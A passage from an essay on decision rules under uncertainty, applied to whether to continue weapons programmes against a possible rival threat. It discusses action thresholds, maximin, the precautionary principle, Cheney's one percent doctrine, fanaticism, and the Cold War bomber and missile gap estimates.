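| None | – | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 21 | 2.1% |
| 2% | 10,000 | 201 | 20.1% |
| 2% | 50,000 | 1,001 | None: stop even if the threat is certain |

When the two disasters are the same size, the threshold is roughly the chance that the programme causes one, so continuing is justified only if the rival is more likely to cause a catastrophe than the programme is. Worst-case reasoners often get very low thresholds because they count a 1 percent chance of catastrophe from the rival but leave out a similar chance from their own side. If the programme also has only a one in ten chance of countering the rival, the threshold in the third row rises from 2.1 to 21 percent.

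In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas recounts that several Manhattan Project physicists realised before the first nuclear test in 1945 that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe investigated and found the probability infinitesimally small. It had to be that small because the disaster would have been so large. If burning the atmosphere would be a million times worse than a rival's monopoly on the bomb, a one in a million chance of it would be as bad on average as the monopoly itself, and no threat from Germany could have justified the test.

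### Counting the same caution twice

When missing a real threat is the costlier error, that should lower the threshold for action but not change the estimated probability of the threat. How terrible a German bomb would have been is no evidence that Germany was building one. Suppose the probability of a threat is 2 percent, stopping when the threat is real costs 19, and continuing when it is not costs 1. The threshold for continuing is then 5 percent, and the government should stop, because the expected regret is 0.38 for stopping and 0.98 for continuing. But suppose the analysts, worried about the consequences of being wrong, triple their estimate to 6 percent. That exceeds the threshold, so the policymaker continues the programme. The high cost of underestimation has been counted twice, once in the threshold and once in the probability.

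Tripling the estimate has the same effect as cutting the threshold from 5 percent to about 1.7 percent, which would be correct if the error-cost ratio were 59 to 1. The policymaker believes the ratio is 19 to 1 and does not know that anyone has changed it.

Regulators have done something similar with health risks. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine an agency choosing between two sets of assumptions, one implying 1 case of cancer per 100,000 people and the other 10. They write that most agencies would use the higher figure even if it were much less likely to be accurate. An honest estimate would weight each figure by its probability, because using only the likelier one would ignore the chance that the other is right. If the lower figure has four chances in five of being correct, the average is 2.8 cases per 100,000, which already accounts for the worse possibility.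 The Mercatus Center (2012), a market-oriented research centre, describes it as a long-standing maxim that officials should keep the assessment of a risk separate from the decision about how to manage it, and complains that American regulators have blurred the two.

Intelligence estimates make this kind of hedging hard to spot because they rarely contain numbers. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, examined 379 declassified American estimates from 1964 to 1994. Only 16 gave any numerical probability, even counting phrases like "close to even", and 200 discussed a single possibility without explaining any alternative. A policymaker who reads that an attack is "a serious possibility" cannot tell whether the analyst thinks it is likely or only that it would be terrible. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend stating likelihoods and consequences separately.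 They warn against probability neglect, which means focusing on how bad an outcome would be while giving little thought to its likelihood. They warn equally against the opposite mistake, consequence neglect, so their advice does not favour complacency.

Double counting can also make a threat look smaller than it is. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe models in which the same medical event helps to define both the probability of disease and the cost of having it. A similar mistake is easy to make with a rival. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the rival is close to a weapon, and a 50 percent chance that it would use the weapon if it had one. Multiplying 5 percent by the full harm of the weapon's use gives the same answer as multiplying 10 percent by half that harm, but multiplying 5 percent by half the harm discounts for non-use twice. Before applying the formula, analysts need to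 define what "the threat is real" means and measure U and O for exactly that event.

### Should the cost of error affect what scientists assert?

Analysts who raise an estimate for safety's sake might appeal to a well-known argument from Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how sure the scientist has to be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be", in effect applying the action threshold to assertions. We should want to be surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how high a probability the scientists of the Manhattan Project had demanded for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur, and whether they had put the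 question to themselves in that form.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and leave decisions to the people who have to act. Suppose tests make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability might be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys but too low for inoculating children, so a single verdict could not serve both the vet and the doctor. Adopting the strictest standard would not solve this, because it would be wrong for the vet.

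Jeffrey's point applies to the German bomb, because several decisions in 1944 depended on the same estimate. Giving some officers Geiger counters for the Normandy landings cost little, so a tiny probability was enough to justify it, whereas building an atomic bomb needed a much larger one. An estimate that analysts had raised to suit one of these decisions would have been wrong for the other. Jeffrey also noted that people can act on a long shot without believing in it. Socrates argued that people should inquire even if knowledge might be unobtainable. Using numbers he chose for amusement, Jeffrey found that inquiry was rational at a probability as low as 0.001. He wrote that the faith involved is commitment to a line of action, and this was the only kind of faith Rotblat had left in 1944.

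Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can just report probabilities. He wrote that reporting a probability of 2 percent means accepting the hypothesis that it is 2 percent, which again requires judging that the evidence is good enough. Douglas repeats the point and says that, to her knowledge, his critics never addressed it. Jeffrey did, though briefly. He said that accepting hypotheses about probabilities was not the scientist's business either, and conceded that difficulties of this sort might be fatal to his own view. The objection seems to matter less in practice. If the threshold is 5 percent, a government should make the same decision whether the analyst reports 1.5 percent or 3 percent, but the objection is serious when the probability is close to the threshold.

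Douglas makes the better objection that judgement enters before anyone calculates a probability. In a study completed in 1978, scientists fed rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many showed cancer. Counting too few cancers would lead to weak regulation of dioxin, while counting too many would lead to needless regulation. She argues that scientists must consider which error is worse when they classify a doubtful slide.

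Intelligence analysts classify doubtful evidence all the time, as they did with the photographs of Bisingen. Suppose four signs of a rival's programme are neutral, but a cautious analyst reads each one as multiplying the odds of a threat by 1.5. Together these readings multiply the odds by about five, which raises an unbiased estimate of 2 percent to 9 percent. Each reading would look reasonable by itself, so this kind of double counting is harder to catch than a deliberate tripling of the estimate.

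Douglas allows values to help determine "how much evidence we require", but not to take the place of evidence. *Douglas on values*, a 2013 critique, finds this distinction ambiguous between two interpretations, both with weaknesses. Suppose an analyst labels a site in an unclear photograph a uranium plant because missing one would be disastrous. The analyst could say that they had merely required less evidence, but a colleague could say, just as plausibly, that the analyst had treated fear as evidence.

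Stamenkovic (2024) observes that philosophers have moved towards giving values more influence in science, and Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientists who advise governments cannot avoid making such judgements. Even if that is true, advisers can disclose them. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests that advisers set out social values as separate premises without committing themselves to them. An analyst could report a 2 percent chance on an even reading of the evidence, and 9 percent if every doubtful sign counts against the rival. The policymaker would then know which figure already includes a margin of safety, and could compare the other with the threshold. Rudner's argument does not support an analyst who triples the number without saying so, because he thought objectivity required scientists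 to be precise about their value judgements.

### What the formula leaves open

The formula turns p, U and O into a decision, but their values have to come from elsewhere. No one can find the probability that a rival has a secret programme by counting past cases, because there are too few and they differ too much. Jeffrey noted that some statisticians think no numerical probability is justified in many situations. Rules such as maximin, which selects the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, are attractive partly because they need no probability. People who do give a probability can be more or less sure of it. If their estimate lies somewhere between 1 and 5 percent and the threshold is 2.1 percent, the calculation does not show whether to act, but it does give a reason to investigate further.

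U and O depend partly on values. In one version of their model, Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients decide how heavily to weigh the harm of treatment against the harm of the disease. A patient who minds bleeding twice as much as a clot has twice the threshold of one who minds them equally, and neither has made a mistake. Two physicists could likewise agree on every fact about Germany and disagree about whether to stay on the programme, because one thought it much worse to bring a new weapon into the world. U and O also depend on facts, such as how often dangerous programmes have led to accidents and what happened to countries that underestimated a rival, for which history provides some evidence.

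The formula also uses the same p whether a government continues or stops its programme. That is reasonable for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug, because the decision does not change the patient's chance of being ill. But a rival may speed up when it sees a programme continue, which makes the threat more likely. Using one p for both choices then makes continuing look better than it is.

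## Decision rules that set probability aside

The threshold formula needs a probability, and a planner with as little information as Vannevar Bush had in December 1942 may not trust any number. Decision theorists have devised rules for that situation, in which the planner compares how bad the possible outcomes are and ignores how likely they are. If such a rule is sound, it could support premise 4, the step from unequal errors to acting on the worse possibility.

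The two tables below give losses, so smaller numbers are better. In table A the programme is merely expensive. It causes a loss of 1 and always prevents a rival monopoly, which would cause a loss of 1,000.

| Table A | The threat is real | There is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1 | 1 |
| Stop | 1,000 | 0 |

In table B, the programme itself can end in a disaster of size 1,000. Nobody knows whether the threat is real or whether the programme would go wrong if it ran, so there are four possible situations.

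| Table B | Threat, programme safe | Threat, programme goes wrong | No threat, programme safe | No threat, programme goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1 | 1,001 | 1 | 1,001 |
| Stop | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

### Maximin and minimax regret

A planner who follows maximin finds the worst outcome in each row and picks the row where it is least bad. In table A the worst outcome is a loss of 1 for continuing and 1,000 for stopping, so the planner continues. In table B it is a loss of 1,001 for continuing and 1,000 for stopping, so the planner stops.

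A tiny difference between the worst outcomes decides table B, and the odds have no effect. The planner would stop even if the threat were almost certain and the programme had one chance in a billion of going wrong. If the programme's disaster had a size of 900 instead of 1,000, the planner would continue, even if that disaster were almost certain and the threat had one chance in a billion. Because the choice depends only on which catastrophe is worse, maximin gives no answer to someone who cannot rank a rival's monopoly against a disaster of their own making.

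The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In table A the largest regret is 1 for continuing and 999 for stopping, so the planner continues. In table B it is 1,001 for continuing, which occurs if there is no threat and the programme goes wrong, and 999 for stopping. The planner therefore stops, but the margin is again too small to trust.

The two rules can also lead to different choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody knows why. The death of the lake would be a loss of 12. Adding iron acetate would harm animals that drink the water, a loss of 5, and it might save the lake, prove unnecessary, or fail. At worst, adding it leads to a dead lake and sick animals, a loss of 17, so a follower of maximin does nothing.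 But the largest regret from adding it is 5, and the largest from doing nothing is 7, so a follower of minimax regret adds it.

A bomb that comes too late, like iron acetate that fails to save the lake, adds to the loss without preventing the disaster. Suppose table A had a third column, in which the threat is real but the programme finishes too late to counter it. Continuing would bring a loss of 1,001 and stopping a loss of 1,000. A follower of maximin would then stop, even though the programme is still merely expensive, while a follower of minimax regret would still continue. No weapons programme is sure to finish in time, and by late 1944 Rotblat expected the war in Europe to end before the American one finished. So maximin, the rule people most often associate with preparing for the worst, supports continuing in table A only because the table assumes that the programme works.

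Minimax regret therefore suits the argument for continuing better, but when there are only two possible situations, as in table A, it implicitly treats them as equally likely. A follower continues whenever the regret from underestimation, U, is larger than the regret from overestimation, O. If U is ten times O, the action threshold is about 9 percent, but a follower of minimax regret would continue even after the Strasbourg papers, when the chance of a German bomb was perhaps 1 in 400.

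### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle comes from environmental and health policy. Its basic idea is "better safe than sorry", but it has many versions. Under the mild version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, governments may not use scientific doubt as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" when serious or irreversible harm threatens the environment. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 supported a stronger version, in which people should take precautions against threatened harm even when science has not fully established the cause, and whoever proposes a risky activity should bear the burden of proof.

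In table A, both versions favour continuing if one treats the rival as the source of the threatened harm. Doubts about the German programme would not justify giving up a cheap defence against it. However, the Rio version applies only to "cost-effective" measures, and judging cost-effectiveness usually requires some idea of how likely the harm is.

In table B the programme is a risky activity, and under the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle its builders would have to show that it is safe. Groves had put the burden of proof on those who doubted the German threat, requiring "positive knowledge" that Germany was not building a bomb. Someone who applies the principle to both dangers has to continue the programme to guard against the rival and also stop it because it has not been shown to be safe.

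The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers this the principle's most serious problem. He argues in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", and so offers no guidance. For example, restricting genetically modified crops might prevent ecological damage but might also cause deaths from hunger.

Defenders reply that Sunstein has attacked a version of the principle that almost nobody holds. Most versions, they say, apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This is a good reply for table A, where one danger is a thousand times larger than the other, but in table B both dangers are severe. The philosopher Daniel Steel has a better answer. He requires that a version of the principle not forbid the precaution it recommends. If it does, he would demand stronger evidence of harm until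 the contradiction disappears. In table B that means asking which catastrophe has more evidence behind it, which brings likelihood back into the decision, at least roughly.

Martin Peterson, another philosopher, once proposed a precautionary rule that excludes any option with some chance, however small, of an outcome worse than a fixed threshold. In table A the rule excludes stopping and leaves continuing. In table B it excludes both options, so the planner has nothing left to choose.

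Peterson later argued that precautionary rules of this kind are inconsistent with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Some defenders answered that his proof assumed too much knowledge, because these rules are meant for cases where people cannot estimate even relative likelihoods or compare the values at stake. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends his results to many such cases, which makes that answer much harder to defend.

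### When maximin is defensible

Maximin was a leading rule for choice under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until theorists noticed how strange its results could be. The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known attack on it in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975). He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. A follower of maximin compares only the worst outcomes, a poor job in New York and death in a plane crash on the way to Chicago, and so must stay in New York however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job, and for the same reason could never cross a street.

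Harsanyi's basic objection to maximin is that it makes behaviour depend wholly on unlikely misfortunes, however little probability one assigns to them. In table A, a planner who follows maximin continues whether the chance of a real threat is 99 percent or one in a billion. At one in a billion, the average loss from stopping is 0.000001, while continuing brings a certain loss of 1. The same planner would stop if the chance fell from one in a billion to zero.

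Harsanyi was replying to the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to work out which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Rawls did not recommend the rule for every decision. He thought it made sense when three conditions held together:

- Nobody can know the likelihoods of the outcomes, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
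- The people deciding care little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes nobody could accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to define when precaution is reasonable, and added that the outcomes must be realistic. Buying insurance is his everyday example. Harsanyi's New Yorker does not meet the conditions, because the odds of a crash are well known and the Chicago job matters a great deal.

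Table A can meet these conditions. If nobody can estimate the threat, the money saved by stopping matters little and a rival's monopoly would be intolerable, then continuing is reasonable insurance, provided the programme works. American leaders came fairly close to meeting the conditions in 1942. Their information was poor, they were already spending heavily on the war, and a German bomb was a realistic possibility. By December 1944 the first condition no longer held, because the Strasbourg papers supported a fairly secure estimate of the threat.

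Table B fails the conditions whatever the evidence, because neither option guarantees the tolerable minimum that makes maximin attractive. Some moral arguments for precaution have the same limit. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon argues for strict climate policy by comparing two worst cases, "Unnecessary Expenditure" if the precautions turn out to be needless and "Methane Nightmare" if nobody takes them. Her choice has the form of table A, so her argument would not apply to a precaution whose own worst case was catastrophic.

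Harsanyi also replied that maximin gives sensible results only where its choice matches, or nearly matches, the one with the best expected value. Gardiner's conditions partly support him. The second and third together require a very high error-cost ratio, and the realism requirement sets a minimum probability. The conditions therefore cover many of the cases in which the probability of the threat would exceed the action threshold anyway.

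Philosophers have not settled how high that floor should be. According to Jeroen Hopster, everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy. Henry Shue calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement". David Resnik, who defends a version of the principle, counts a threat as plausible even if it will almost certainly never happen, provided there are scientific reasons to take it seriously. By that test, a German effort to separate uranium was plausible in 1942, because the physics was sound and Germany had the industry. Oppenheimer's suggestion that a German might do it in a kitchen sink was much weaker, since nobody could describe a method that would work.

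### Unknown odds and caution about risk

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two milder ways to give bad outcomes extra weight: aversion to unknown odds, and aversion to risk even when the odds are known.

Daniel Ellsberg illustrated aversion to unknown odds with a puzzle published in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they expect fewer than 30 black balls. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if they expect more than 30. No single estimate fits both choices. People seem to prefer known odds, so they treat the unknown proportion pessimistically each time.

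This can favour continuing if only the odds of a secret threat are unknown, but it may not if the programme's own odds are unknown too. Suppose the chance of a real threat is between 0.5 and 5 percent. In table A a pessimist assumes 5 percent, which makes the average loss from stopping 50, and continues. But if the programme's chance of countering the threat is also unknown, the pessimist must assume it will fail. Continuing then brings a loss of 51, and the pessimist stops. In table B the chance that the programme goes wrong may be just as uncertain, and if it too could be as high as 5 percent, continuing again brings a loss of 51.

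The philosopher Nikhil Venkatesh finds the same difficulty in Ellsberg's own life. Ellsberg was sure to lose his career by leaking the Pentagon Papers and expected to spend the rest of his life in prison, while nobody could calculate the chance that the leak would help end the Vietnam War. Someone who gives more weight to what they know than to what they guess would have advised him to keep quiet. An engineer who followed the same rule could leave a weapons programme, because its costs are known and the protection it offers is a guess.

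A person can also be cautious when the odds are known. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Lara Buchak (2019) defends a rule that gives worse outcomes more weight than their probability, while still giving better outcomes some weight. In one version, a person replaces the chance of doing better than the worst outcome with the square of that chance. If there is a 98 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, the person gives the good outcome a weight of about 96 percent and the disaster about 4 percent instead of 2. Buchak thinks a wide range of such attitudes is reasonable, though not unlimited caution. She argues that someone choosing for other people without knowing their attitudes to risk should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be.

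That seems to suit a government protecting its citizens. In table A, the squared version halves the action threshold, from 0.1 percent to about 0.05 percent. In table B, if the programme has a 2 percent chance of disaster, the squared version lowers the threshold only from 2.1 percent to about 2.05 percent, because it adds nearly as much weight to the programme's disaster as to the rival's.

### The one percent doctrine

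Dick Cheney's remark that a 1 percent chance should be treated as a certainty is the best-known modern statement of a rule for action that leaves probability out. The journalist Ron Suskind reported it in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001 the CIA briefed Cheney on a meeting in Kandahar a few weeks before the attacks of 11 September. Osama bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, had talked there with Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a former senior figure in Pakistan's atomic energy commission. A Libyan informant had said that Mahmood's organisation once offered to help Libya build nuclear weapons. In Time's *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, an excerpt from the book, Cheney calls the danger a "low-probability, high-impact event" and says the country has to respond to it in a new way. He then makes the 1 percent remark and adds, "It's not about our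 analysis".

Cheney was talking about one suspicion, that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaida. Some responses would have made sense even if the chance was only 1 percent, such as questioning the scientists, which would have taken little effort. Suskind argues that the remark became a general standard that guided American policy for years, and in The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* he describes that standard as "mere suspicion".

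Sunstein criticised the doctrine in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). His main objection, as Jeremy Waldron explains in his review for the London Review of Books, is that it takes too little account of the harm the response may do. Sunstein calls the dangers that a precaution creates or increases "substitute risks", and holds governments responsible for those too. City Journal's review gives the example of a cargo ship that might be carrying a nuclear weapon. A strict follower of the doctrine would have to close America's borders, and the resulting poverty might kill thousands of people. Sunstein still allows worst-case action in a few situations, particularly where nobody can know the probability.

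Waldron applies the objection to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Some officials sincerely thought that Iraq might have weapons of mass destruction, and he suggests that they would have put the chance at one in three or one in five. Iraq had none, and he writes that the invasion led to tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths and a civil war. Officials who put the chance at one in five could have justified invading without Cheney's rule, but only if they believed that leaving a real arsenal alone would be more than four times as bad as invading when there was none. Under the rule they did not have to make that comparison, because it treats the threat as certain and so ignores the possibility that there are no weapons.

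The doctrine also fails in table B. If a 1 percent chance of catastrophe from a rival counts as a certainty, so does a 1 percent chance that the programme goes wrong. The planner must then choose between two certain disasters of nearly the same size.

### What is possible and what is probable

Cheney's remark concerned a single threat, but neorealist scholars of international relations think that states respond to every threat as if the possibility of conflict were enough. Brooks argues that neorealism does not rest on expected value, because a state that always prepares for the worst ignores likelihood, though he notes that most scholars had assumed it did. Such a state's behaviour is closer to minimax, the rule of minimising the largest possible loss, which is maximin stated in terms of losses.

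According to neorealists, a rational state puts military readiness ahead of economic strength whenever the two conflict. But economic strength pays for future armies, so a state that always puts readiness first is also putting its present safety ahead of its future safety. Postclassical realists think that states respond to the probability of conflict, which depends on technology, geography and economic pressures as well as the balance of military power.

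The difference between possibility and probability also affects which remedy a worst-case reasoner should choose. Brooks explains that some realists expect states to weaken a rising power before it becomes dominant, because it might turn aggressive. Realists who weigh probabilities reply that preventive war is risky and costly, so it adds to security only if there is a significant chance that the rival will attack later. Someone who acted on mere possibility might therefore have to attack the rival instead of continuing the dangerous programme.

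Brooks describes theories of how states behave, and he leaves open whether the neorealist description is useful. Even an accurate description would not show that states are right to behave this way. He finds that neorealism depends on the psychological assumption that the people who run states are characteristically very fearful. He also mentions prospect theory, which describes people as exaggerating rare and dramatic dangers, and as valuing a cut in the risk of a catastrophe from 10 percent to zero far more than a cut from 20 percent to 10. These habits may explain why worst-case arguments persuade people, but they do not make the arguments sound.

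### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Some people keep probability in the calculation but assign stakes so large that it hardly matters. If underestimating a rival would be a million times as bad as overestimating it, a chance of about one in a million that the rival has the feared capability is enough to justify continuing the programme, and if the stakes are unlimited, any chance above zero is enough.

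Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that one should believe in God, however doubtful God's existence is. Believers give up a little in this life and, if God exists, gain an infinite reward, which remains infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero. The philosopher Stephen Haller, in *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, makes a parallel argument for precautions against global catastrophe. He thinks it should persuade even people who are not convinced by the models that predict one.

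The usual reply to Pascal is that there are many possible gods. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason in exactly the same way, and one can also imagine a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Each possibility carries an infinite stake, so the wager no longer favours any one belief. The same problem affects worst-case arguments for a dangerous programme. Someone who says that a rival's weapon has one chance in a million of ending civilisation must also consider the chance that the programme itself will do so, perhaps because thieves steal the weapon it produces or its builders start a war with it. One can usually find an equally remote catastrophe that the programme could cause.

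The reply does not prove that the two chances are equal. If there is good evidence that the rival's catastrophe is twice as likely, enormous stakes make that difference decisive. But such evidence seldom exists for events this remote, and a planner who claims to know that one chance is two in a million and the other is one in a million is probably guessing.

Infinite stakes cause another difficulty, which the philosopher Alan Hájek has raised against Pascal's wager. If believing in God has infinite expected value, so does tossing a coin to decide whether to believe, because half of infinity is infinity. By the same arithmetic, a country that stopped its programme but kept a slight chance of restarting it would do as well as one that continued. Most philosophers therefore discuss stakes that are finite but arbitrarily large.

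Fanaticism, in the technical sense, is the view that for any sure benefit and any tiny probability, there is some benefit so large that having that chance of it is better than the sure one. Most people find this absurd, but Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) that the alternatives are worse.

One of his arguments is a chain of small steps. Suppose a person can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a 99.9 percent chance of saving a million. The gamble seems better. A second gamble, which cuts the chance by another thousandth of itself and multiplies the number of people by a thousand again, seems better still, and so does each one after it. After about 14,000 steps the chance is less than one in a million. Anyone who rejects the last gamble must say that at some step a minute drop in probability outweighed a thousandfold gain, or that a series of improvements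 can end in something worse.

Wilkinson's argument, which is strong and may be right, gives no particular support to continuing a programme, because a consistent fanatic has to count the remote catastrophes the programme might cause as well as those it might prevent.

The opposing view is that rational people may ignore chances below some cut-off. In the eighteenth century the French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within a day, which such men do not worry about. Regulators have a similar *de minimis* rule, which treats some risks as too small to regulate. Carter and Peterson examine whether the precautionary principle can be combined with it. A cut-off would block Pascal's reasoning but not most worst-case arguments about rivals, because the odds in those arguments are higher. Cheney's 1 percent is a hundred times Buffon's figure,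 and the 1 in 400 chance of a German bomb is 25 times as high. The threshold formula works in the ordinary way for odds of that size, so using it does not require taking a side on fanaticism.

The effect of a cut-off also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose a rival could reach a weapon by any of 20 secret routes, each with a chance of 1 in 15,000. If that is below the cut-off, someone who considers the routes one at a time ignores them all, though their combined chance is about 1 in 750. A programme's leaders can overlook its own dangers in the same way. If it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster each year and they ignore that chance at each annual renewal, they will have accepted a risk of about 1 in 400 over 50 years.

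A fixed probability cut-off is dangerous when the stakes are very large. Under Buffon's rule, a physicist in 1945 could have ignored a 1 in 20,000 chance that the first nuclear test would burn the atmosphere.

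## What each kind of error has cost

Premise 2 of the argument for continuing is that underestimating a rival does far more harm than overestimating it. Governments have released many of their secret estimates, so historians can compare what analysts feared with what the rival had. Harm that followed an underestimate counts towards U, the regret from underestimation, only if a larger programme would have prevented it.

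### The bomber gap

At an air show in 1955, Soviet pilots flew past the stand in Bison bombers, long-range jets that looked comparable to the American B-52. They apparently had ten aircraft and flew them past repeatedly in different formations, so observers thought there were at least 20. Since part of any fleet is always out of service, Western analysts inferred that there might be 40. Those ten were probably all the Bisons that existed, according to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history of American estimates in the 1950s.

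In March 1956, American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bison and 35 Bear heavy bombers, and forecast that it would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. They admitted that they had too little intelligence to say with confidence how large a fleet the Soviet Union planned, so they relied on what its leaders ought to want. They reasoned that those leaders would need to threaten America's nuclear forces, would have to rely on aircraft until missiles were ready, and would therefore build many bombers.

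Defense Secretary Charles Wilson raised the B-52 production goal from 17 a month to 20, though the factories were making about six, according to TIME's *Airplane Slowdown*. In mid-1956 the Senate voted to give the Air Force nearly $1 billion more than the administration wanted, The Press' *U.S. Vote For Air Power* (1956) reported.

By May 1957 the CIA's Board of National Estimates believed that Soviet units had 35 to 45 Bison bombers and 30 to 40 Bears. Analysts had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears for that summer. The board's memorandum, *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), questioned correcting one part of the estimate by itself and proposed waiting for the annual review. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson cut the B-52 goal to 15 a month anyway and said that American intelligence had overrated Soviet production. The Soviet Union built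 fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service.

This overestimate cost fairly little. The government spent money on bombers sooner than it needed to, and it discovered most of the mistake within about two years. *Are you really in a race?* describes the growth of the American fleet to more than 2,500 bombers as a response to the supposed gap, but many of them were medium-range B-47s that the Air Force had ordered before the air show.

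### The missile gap

The missile forecasts were less accurate. Analysts feared that by mid-1961 the Soviet Union might have enough intercontinental missiles to destroy American bombers on the ground before they could retaliate.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 by some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| 1958 | Capacity for 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
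| February 1960 | 140 to 200 in mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 already in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 already in place |
| Garthoff's later figure for 1961 | 4 |

*SNIE 11-10-57*, the December 1957 estimate, "arbitrarily" defined a substantial capability as 500 missiles in the hands of trained units, then estimated how soon the Soviet Union could reach it. The 1958 estimate, reproduced in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, used the same figure. A footnote there explains that the analysts chose 100 and 500 to give some measure of what the Soviet Union could produce and deploy, not to estimate how many missiles it would probably have. They had no direct evidence that it was preparing to produce any. A reader who skipped the footnote could easily mistake a statement about capability for a forecast.

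In February 1960, American analysts first forecast a probable number of Soviet long-range missiles. For mid-1961 the CIA expected 150, the Army and Navy 50, and the Air Force 200, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). All three figures were far too high. The Air Force, which operated America's own intercontinental missiles, had the most to gain from a high figure.

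In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who directed the CIA's estimates, drafted a note explaining why those on Soviet missiles included numbers. The evidence on production and deployment was so poor that his staff would have preferred to "pass over it completely", but they felt they had no choice because the Soviet missile was the "single unanswerable threat" to American security. His draft appears in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), alongside a 1968 review by CIA official Howard Stoertz. Stoertz adds that the estimators would not treat a lack of firm evidence of deployment as a sign that there was none. The importance of the missiles was a good reason to look harder for them, but it was not evidence of how many there were.

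Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the urn puzzle, believed the forecasts. He spent the summer of 1958 at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the Air Force, and later joined its permanent staff. His colleagues were preoccupied with preventing a Soviet surprise attack. He worked seventy hours a week that summer, reading secret studies, and he did not join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted that he would live to collect it. In his memoir, quoted in *Are you really in a race?*, he recalls learning in 1961 that the Soviet Union had "exactly four" intercontinental missiles, all at Plesetsk, against about forty American ones.

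The declassified estimates only partly confirm this. The essay dates the discovery to an estimate of 7 June 1961, but that estimate gave a figure of 50 to 100 launchers. In early September the CIA's acting director, Cabell, told the White House that this was "probably too high" (*Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, 1961). The revised estimate, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), gave a range of 10 to 25. The analysts set the low end to allow for "a few launchers" at the test range and one other site, perhaps Plesetsk, and the high end to allow for sites they had not found. On those figures, forty American missiles outnumbered the Soviet ones by 1.6 to 4 to one, not ten to one. The Air Force's intelligence chief still dissented, putting the Soviet force at about 50.

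Analysts later lowered the range again, so Ellsberg was probably right about the number of missiles but wrong about how early the government had settled on such a low estimate. His inference holds for either figure. The Soviet Union's only chance to build a missile force that could disarm America in one strike was from 1959 to 1962, and it had not tried. He concluded that Soviet leaders were probably not pursuing world conquest as Hitler had.

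In December 1962 McNamara advised President Kennedy to take the number of strategic weapons the country required, "double it and buy it", because the country could not risk having too few (conversation printed in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction*, 2014). As the build-up continued, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers by 1967. The forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons. According to McNamara, delivering 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

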